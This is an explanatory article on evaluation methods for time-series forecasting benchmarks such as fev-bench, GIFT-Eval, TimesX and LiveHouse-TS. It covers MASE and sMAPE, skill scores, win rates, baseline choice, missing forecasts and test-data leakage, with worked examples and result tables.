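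One reason is that these benchmarks mix different kinds of data. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) score forecasts of daily product sales, which are often zero, and weather measurements, which can be negative. On such data, sMAPE would give many small errors its maximum of 200. They chose MASE because it has no units and handles both trends and zeros in the test period well. They also checked that its denominator never came close to zero in their data.

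A plain mean of MASE across datasets would give most weight to the datasets on which all methods have a high MASE. Many benchmarks therefore divide each method's MASE on a dataset by that of the seasonal naive forecast, then take the geometric mean of these ratios across datasets.

### GIFT-Eval

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) assembles 23 datasets with about 144,000 series, recorded at intervals from ten seconds to a year. It reserves the last 10 percent of each dataset for testing and uses consecutive test windows, each as long as the horizon. Many datasets appear at three horizons. The medium and long horizons are 10 and 15 times the short one, so a 48-step task also has 480-step and 720-step versions. The benchmark has 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon.

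In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) follow GIFT-Eval's conventions in a newer benchmark, TimesX, which pairs 190 series with related text. For each series, they divide a method's average MASE over all test windows by the seasonal naive forecast's average, then take the geometric mean of the ratios.

In GIFT-Eval, each of the 97 combinations counts once, however many series it contains. A mean across series would instead mostly measure accuracy on economic and financial series, which make up 69 percent of the total. But a dataset with three horizons counts three times, and Shchur and colleagues object that such tasks are correlated and add little information.

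Published descriptions of GIFT-Eval also differ on its point-forecast measure. Wen and colleagues list MAPE, while Liu and colleagues list normalised MASE, so readers should check which one a quoted score uses.

### From forecasts to a skill score in fev-bench

fev-bench has 100 tasks from 96 datasets. Each task specifies a dataset, a frequency, a horizon and a set of forecast origins. Datasets with fewer than 10 series have up to 20 origins, those with 10 to 2,000 series have up to 10, and larger ones have a single origin.

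For each task, the benchmark averages a method's MASE over series, time steps and origins, and divides the result by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE. If a method scores 0.9 on a task and the seasonal naive forecast scores 1.2, the error ratio is 0.75. If its ratios on two other tasks are 0.5 and 1.2, the geometric mean of the three is 0.766. The skill score is one minus this, or 23.4 percent, which means that the method's errors are typically 23.4 percent smaller than the baseline's. For R tasks, the formula is

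skill score = 1 − exp(Σ ln(Eᵣ / Bᵣ) / R)

Here Eᵣ is the method's MASE on task r, and Bᵣ is the MASE of the baseline, a seasonal naive forecast. Perfect forecasts score 100 percent, and a method worse than the baseline scores below zero.

Shchur and colleagues clip ratios to the range 0.01 to 100 because a near-zero error can dominate a geometric mean. Armstrong and Collopy did much the same in 1992.

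Dividing one MASE by another also reduces the influence of the history. The historical scale cancels out of the ratio when a task has one series and one origin, but when a task has many series, the scale still determines how much each one contributes.

All tasks have equal weight, so the 30,490 daily product series from M5 count as much as a single series of Belgian electricity prices.

fev-bench also reports a win rate. It compares each method with every other method on every task and counts the share of comparisons in which the method has the lower error, with a tie counting as half a win. For M methods, this is the average rank on a different scale:

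win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

Chronos-2, the leading model, has a win rate of 87.2 percent among 21 methods, which corresponds to an average rank of 3.6. Win rates therefore have the same weaknesses as average ranks.

Shchur and colleagues use a bootstrap to check whether one method's lead over another depends on the particular tasks. They draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark's 100, allowing repeats, and recompute the comparison. They do this 1,000 times and report the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results. If the range for the win rate stays above 50 percent, the lead is unlikely to come from a few favourable tasks. A method has to win about 60 of the 100 tasks for this to happen.

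For probabilistic forecasts, Chronos-2 was clearly ahead of every other model, but TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, also pretrained models, were too close to rank. The ranges are probably somewhat too narrow, because the bootstrap treats the 100 tasks as independent even though 15 come from one collection of cloud-monitoring data and some datasets appear at four frequencies.

### Changing the baseline

The seasonal naive forecast is only one possible baseline. Suppose method A has a MASE of 1 on the first of two tasks and 3 on the second, while method B has a MASE of 2 on both. The seasonal naive forecast has MASEs of 2 and 4, and the plain naive forecast has MASEs of 5 and 2. The table shows each method's average error ratio relative to each baseline.

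| Average | Baseline | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Seasonal naive | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| Arithmetic mean | Plain naive | 0.850 | 0.700 |
| Geometric mean | Seasonal naive | 0.612 | 0.707 |
| Geometric mean | Plain naive | 0.548 | 0.632 |

Under the arithmetic mean, A ranks first with one baseline, but B ranks first when the baseline is the plain naive forecast. That forecast has a low error on the second task, so dividing by that error gives the task more weight, and A does worse than B there. Under the geometric mean, A ranks first with either baseline.

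The geometric mean of the ratios equals the geometric mean of the method's errors divided by that of the baseline's errors. Changing the baseline changes only the divisor, which is the same for every method, so A's geometric mean is 0.866 times B's in both cases and would be with any other baseline. This no longer holds if a ratio falls outside the limits of 0.01 and 100 and is replaced.

The skill scores do change, from 38.8 to 45.2 percent for A, so scores from benchmarks with different baselines are not comparable. Within one benchmark, readers can use the same property to compare any two methods. Chronos-2 has a point-forecast skill score of 35.5 percent and TiRex has 30.0 percent. Dividing 0.645 by 0.700 gives 0.921, so Chronos-2's errors are typically 7.9 percent smaller than TiRex's.

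### When win rates and skill scores disagree

The table shows fev-bench's point-forecast results, in percent, for eight methods and the baseline. AutoTheta and AutoETS are automatic versions of classical statistical methods, and the other six are pretrained models.

| Method | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.2 | 35.5 |
| TiRex | 77.0 | 30.0 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 76.1 | 30.2 |
| FlowState | 70.5 | 27.8 |
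| Toto-1.0 | 66.6 | 28.2 |
| TabPFN-TS | 63.9 | 29.8 |
| AutoTheta | 33.3 | 11.0 |
| AutoETS | 33.1 | 2.3 |
| Seasonal naive | 20.0 | 0.0 |

FlowState has a higher win rate than TabPFN-TS but a lower skill score. It beats other methods more often, but its errors are typically 2.8 percent larger than TabPFN-TS's. TabPFN-TS must therefore win by larger margins or lose by smaller ones.

Covariates, additional variables such as prices or weather, are a likely reason. TabPFN-TS can use covariates whose future values are known, while FlowState does not use them. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, using them raises TabPFN-TS's skill score for probabilistic forecasts from 34.1 to 42.5 percent. Large gains on a minority of tasks would help its skill score more than its win rate.

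fev-bench replaced FlowState's results on eight tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model, because FlowState's training data overlapped with those tasks. This is unlikely to explain its lower skill score. To draw level with TabPFN-TS, FlowState's own errors on the eight tasks would have to be about 30 percent below Chronos-Bolt's.

On fev-bench, AutoTheta and AutoETS have almost the same win rate, but AutoETS has a much lower skill score, so its worst forecasts must be far worse than AutoTheta's. The benchmark caps errors at 100 times the baseline's, and two tasks at that cap could account for the whole difference.

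Other studies have found similar disagreements. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of combining forecasts on 50 datasets. Choosing the single model with the best validation score gave the most accurate probabilistic forecasts on nine datasets, more than all but one of the eight representative methods. But its average relative error was 1.001, no better than the baseline of 1 set by the median of all the models' forecasts.

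In TimesX, a language model that revises TimesFM-2.5's forecasts has a better average rank than TimesFM-2.5 alone (5.63 against 5.76) but a slightly worse geometric mean (0.653 against 0.645). Liu and colleagues found that the revisions produced more severe outliers.

### Equal weight for domains or frequencies

fev-bench contains 24 tasks with intervals of 1 to 30 minutes but only 8 monthly ones. To test whether this mixture determines the ranking, Shchur and colleagues divided the tasks into six frequency groups and gave each group the same total weight. A monthly task then counts three times as much as one of the 24 high-frequency tasks. They also tried equal weights for the seven domains, such as energy and retail.

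They report these checks only for the scaled quantile loss, a counterpart of MASE for probabilistic forecasts. The table gives win rates and then skill scores, in percent. TFT is a neural network, CatBoost is a decision-tree method, and the statistical ensemble combines several classical methods.

| Method | Win rate, equal tasks | Win rate, equal frequencies | Win rate, equal domains | Skill score, equal tasks | Skill score, equal frequencies | Skill score, equal domains |
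|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 47.3 | 44.1 | 45.3 |
| TiRex | 83.3 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 42.6 | 40.1 | 41.7 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 80.2 | 42.2 | 39.0 | 41.3 |
| TFT | 51.4 | 45.5 | 48.7 | 32.2 | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 20.7 | 23.2 | 21.5 |
| CatBoost | 34.4 | 31.8 | 33.0 | 23.0 | 20.5 | 20.6 |

The top three keep their order under all three weightings. Lower down, the statistical ensemble overtakes TFT on win rate when frequencies have equal weight, and it overtakes CatBoost on skill score under both alternative weightings. Equal frequency weights raise the share of monthly, quarterly and yearly tasks from 17 percent to a third, which probably favours classical methods. For a company with mostly monthly data, the monthly results are therefore a better guide than the overall ranking.

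### Failed forecasts and leaked test data

A method may fail on some tasks because it runs out of time or memory. Suppose a benchmark has six easy tasks and four hard ones. Method W has an error ratio of 0.5 on each easy task and 0.9 on each hard one. Method V has a ratio of 0.55 on each easy task and produces no forecasts for the hard ones.

| Treatment of V's missing forecasts | V's geometric mean | W's geometric mean |
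|---|---|---|
| Score each method on the tasks it completed | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Score both on the six common tasks | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Give V the baseline's score on the hard tasks | 0.70 | 0.63 |

If a benchmark averages each method's scores over only the tasks that method completed, a method can rank first even though another did better on every task both completed. fev-bench prevents this by using the seasonal naive forecast's score whenever a method fails on a task. It did so for four of the statistical ensemble's 100 results.

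*Pythia* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy in MUSE, another benchmark for forecasting with text. MUSE has 29 groups of tasks and compares each method with the seasonal naive forecast on matching test data. A method therefore gets no credit merely for skipping difficult windows, because the baseline is scored without them too. But two methods may still have completed different windows, and one may have skipped those on which it would have done worst relative to the baseline.

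Pretrained models raise a further problem, because their training data may include the test values. TimesX provides some evidence of how much this can matter. Liu and colleagues scored models on 120 series of weekly search activity, before and after June 2024, when the training data of the language model Gemini-2.0-Flash ended. Gemini's error ratio rose from 0.514 to 0.594. The ratio for TimesFM-2.5, which had not trained on these series, rose only from 0.563 to 0.573, so Gemini went from ahead to behind. The later period may have been harder for language models for some other reason, but DeepSeek-V3, another language model, showed a similar rise.

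fev-bench relies on contributors to declare any overlap between their training data and the tasks. It then replaces the model's results on those tasks with Chronos-Bolt's. The replacements affect 28 tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10 for TimesFM-2.5 and 8 each for FlowState and Toto-1.0.

Shchur and colleagues considered dropping the affected tasks instead. Dropping them only for the model concerned would leave each model with a different set of tasks, while dropping them for all models would shrink the benchmark with each new declaration. As a check, they removed Moirai-2.0 and the 10 tasks affected for any other model, and the ranking on probabilistic forecasts did not change.

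Under replacement, declaring an overlap hurts a model that is better than Chronos-Bolt, even if the model would have done equally well without having seen the data, and helps one that is worse.

### Models that join at different times

LiveHouse-TS avoids leakage by collecting forecasts of values that do not exist yet, such as tomorrow's river level or Bitcoin price. Each model's results begin when it joins, so an early entrant's results may include a volatile month that a later entrant missed.

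Wen and colleagues therefore compare two models only on forecasts that both have made for the same dataset and period. The pair must share at least 30 such tasks across at least five datasets and at least seven days. For each shared task, a model gets half a point for the lower squared error and half for the lower continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the accuracy of a probabilistic forecast. They average these points within each dataset, then across datasets, then across opponents. A model needs at least three eligible opponents for an official rank, and missing comparisons do not count as ties.

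Under this rule, every comparison uses two models' own forecasts, whereas fev-bench sometimes substitutes another model's results. But models in LiveHouse-TS can be compared with different opponents, while fev-bench compares every pair on the same 100 tasks. Suppose a model wins 55 percent of its comparisons against each of two strong opponents and 90 percent against each of three weak ones, for an average of 76 percent. An equally good newcomer that is eligible for comparison with the two strong opponents and only one weak one would average 67 percent.

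Wen and colleagues' main results for June 2026 show why shared forecasts matter. Moirai-2.0 ranked first by CRPS, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, which do well on benchmarks with fixed test data, took the last two places among the eight pretrained models. The researchers attribute this reversal to some models being more robust than others as the data change, but the published errors point to a simpler explanation.

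For temperatures at San Francisco airport, the squared errors of seven methods, including Chronos-2 and the seasonal naive forecast, have standard deviations between 25 and 28. For the other five methods, the standard deviations are all below 4. Methods as different as those seven are unlikely to have such similar high values unless they were all tested on the same difficult period, which the other five probably were not. The CRPS values also seem to be on different scales. For Bitcoin prices, Chronos-2's CRPS is 14 times Moirai-2.0's, although their MAPEs are close, at 1.0 and 0.8 percent.

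In a separate ranking of the same eight models that uses only shared forecasts, Chronos-2 is first by CRPS with a win rate of 63.4 percent, and Moirai-2.0 is third with 54.6 percent. This ranking may cover later dates, so the rule may not account for the whole change.

### How the choice of datasets can change the winner

Researchers who introduce a new model usually choose the datasets they test it on. Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues examined this problem in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2025). Shchur and colleagues cite the paper for the point that minor changes to a benchmark can erase or even reverse small gains.

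In TimesX, the domains a researcher chooses can change which method looks best. The benchmark covers 19 domains with 10 series each, and 10 of the 13 methods rank first in at least one domain. DeepSeek-V3 is eighth overall but first in two of the domains for materials prices. Liu and colleagues also found that rankings are unstable when a benchmark has fewer than 20 series, as similar benchmarks with text often do.

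Even a subset of tasks meant to be representative can change how models rank. fev-bench has a smaller, 20-task version for quick tests. Chronos-2 ranks first on both versions, but TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS switch order. On the full benchmark, TimesFM-2.5 has a slightly higher point-forecast skill score than TabPFN-TS (30.2 against 29.8 percent). On the 20 tasks, TabPFN-TS leads by 37.3 to 32.3 percent.

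How researchers construct the data can also change which method is most accurate. On a benchmark with artificial text descriptions, Gemini-2.0-Flash was far more accurate than TimesFM-2.5, and having Gemini write code to adjust TimesFM-2.5's forecasts worked even better. On the real data and text in TimesX, TimesFM-2.5 was slightly better than Gemini, and the code-based method was worse than both. Liu and colleagues explain that the artificial descriptions often contained exactly the information needed to correct the forecast.

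### Where sMAPE is still in use

In 2026, sMAPE remains common in studies of a single field or an established collection. Kim, McCarthy and Lee averaged it across companies in their study of revenue, Yao and Jiang reported it at three horizons for chaotic systems, and Häußer gave its means and medians for M4 series. LiveHouse-TS calculates it but does not use it for its rankings.

Domagk, Feistel and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters*, used sMAPE to compare eight methods on 716 weekly series from the German and Estonian electricity transmission grids. Each series gives a disturbance, such as voltage flicker, as a percentage of the level that the grid operator plans for. They trained the methods on 105 weeks and forecast the next 52. They calculated each method's sMAPE on every series, ranked the methods on each one, and averaged both the scores and the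 ranks. They also divided each method's mean sMAPE by the seasonal naive forecast's. The table shows five of the eight methods. The two whose names begin with STL separate the seasonal pattern from the rest of the series before forecasting.

| Method | Mean sMAPE | Mean rank | Ratio to seasonal naive | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-ARIMA | 18.22 | 3.34 | 0.873 | 3.90 |
| STL with exponential smoothing | 18.67 | 3.28 | 0.894 | 3.93 |
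| Seasonal ARIMA | 19.38 | 4.08 | 0.928 | 4.08 |
| Seasonal naive | 20.88 | 5.15 | 1.000 | 4.62 |
| Prophet | 21.41 | 4.30 | 1.025 | 4.51 |

Prophet, a widely used forecasting program, has a worse mean sMAPE than the seasonal naive forecast but a better mean rank and a lower mean absolute error. Its mean sMAPE is probably high because a minority of series have large percentage errors. The top two methods also swap places between mean sMAPE and mean rank. Readers can see these disagreements when the summaries are reported together, but not from mean sMAPE alone.

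The most accurate of 988 combinations, the median of four methods' forecasts, reached a mean sMAPE of 17.68. This is 3 percent better than STL-ARIMA, but part of the gain may be luck, because the researchers selected this combination by its score on the same test data.

Domagk and colleagues chose sMAPE because they think its range of 0 to 200 percent makes it a balanced measure. It suits their data fairly well, since the values are positive and have a true zero. It also needs no estimate from the history, whereas the denominator of a yearly seasonal MASE would come from only 53 differences in their 105 weeks of data.

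Another reason to keep sMAPE is that researchers can compare a new method's M4 score with results published since 2018 without rerunning the older methods. Its ceiling is also useful in automatic tests, where nobody inspects each series for failed forecasts.

But sMAPE does not match what the grid operators need, because it penalizes the same error less near the limit, where accuracy matters more. If a disturbance is at 10 percent of the planned level and the forecast is 14, the sAPE is 33.3. If it is at 90 percent and the forecast is 94, the sAPE is only 4.3. Domagk and colleagues plan to develop measures that give more weight to accuracy near the limit. They also call an sMAPE of up to 25 percent "acceptable", but the seasonal naive forecast scores 20.88, so a method can meet that standard without having any skill.

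A benchmark could combine sMAPE with the newer way of summarising results by dividing each dataset's sMAPE by the baseline's and taking the geometric mean of these ratios. This would keep the ranking independent of the baseline and reduce the influence of difficult datasets. But it would not restore the information sMAPE loses near its ceiling. For distant forecasts of series that cross zero, the ratios would often be close to 1 even if one method's absolute errors were much smaller.
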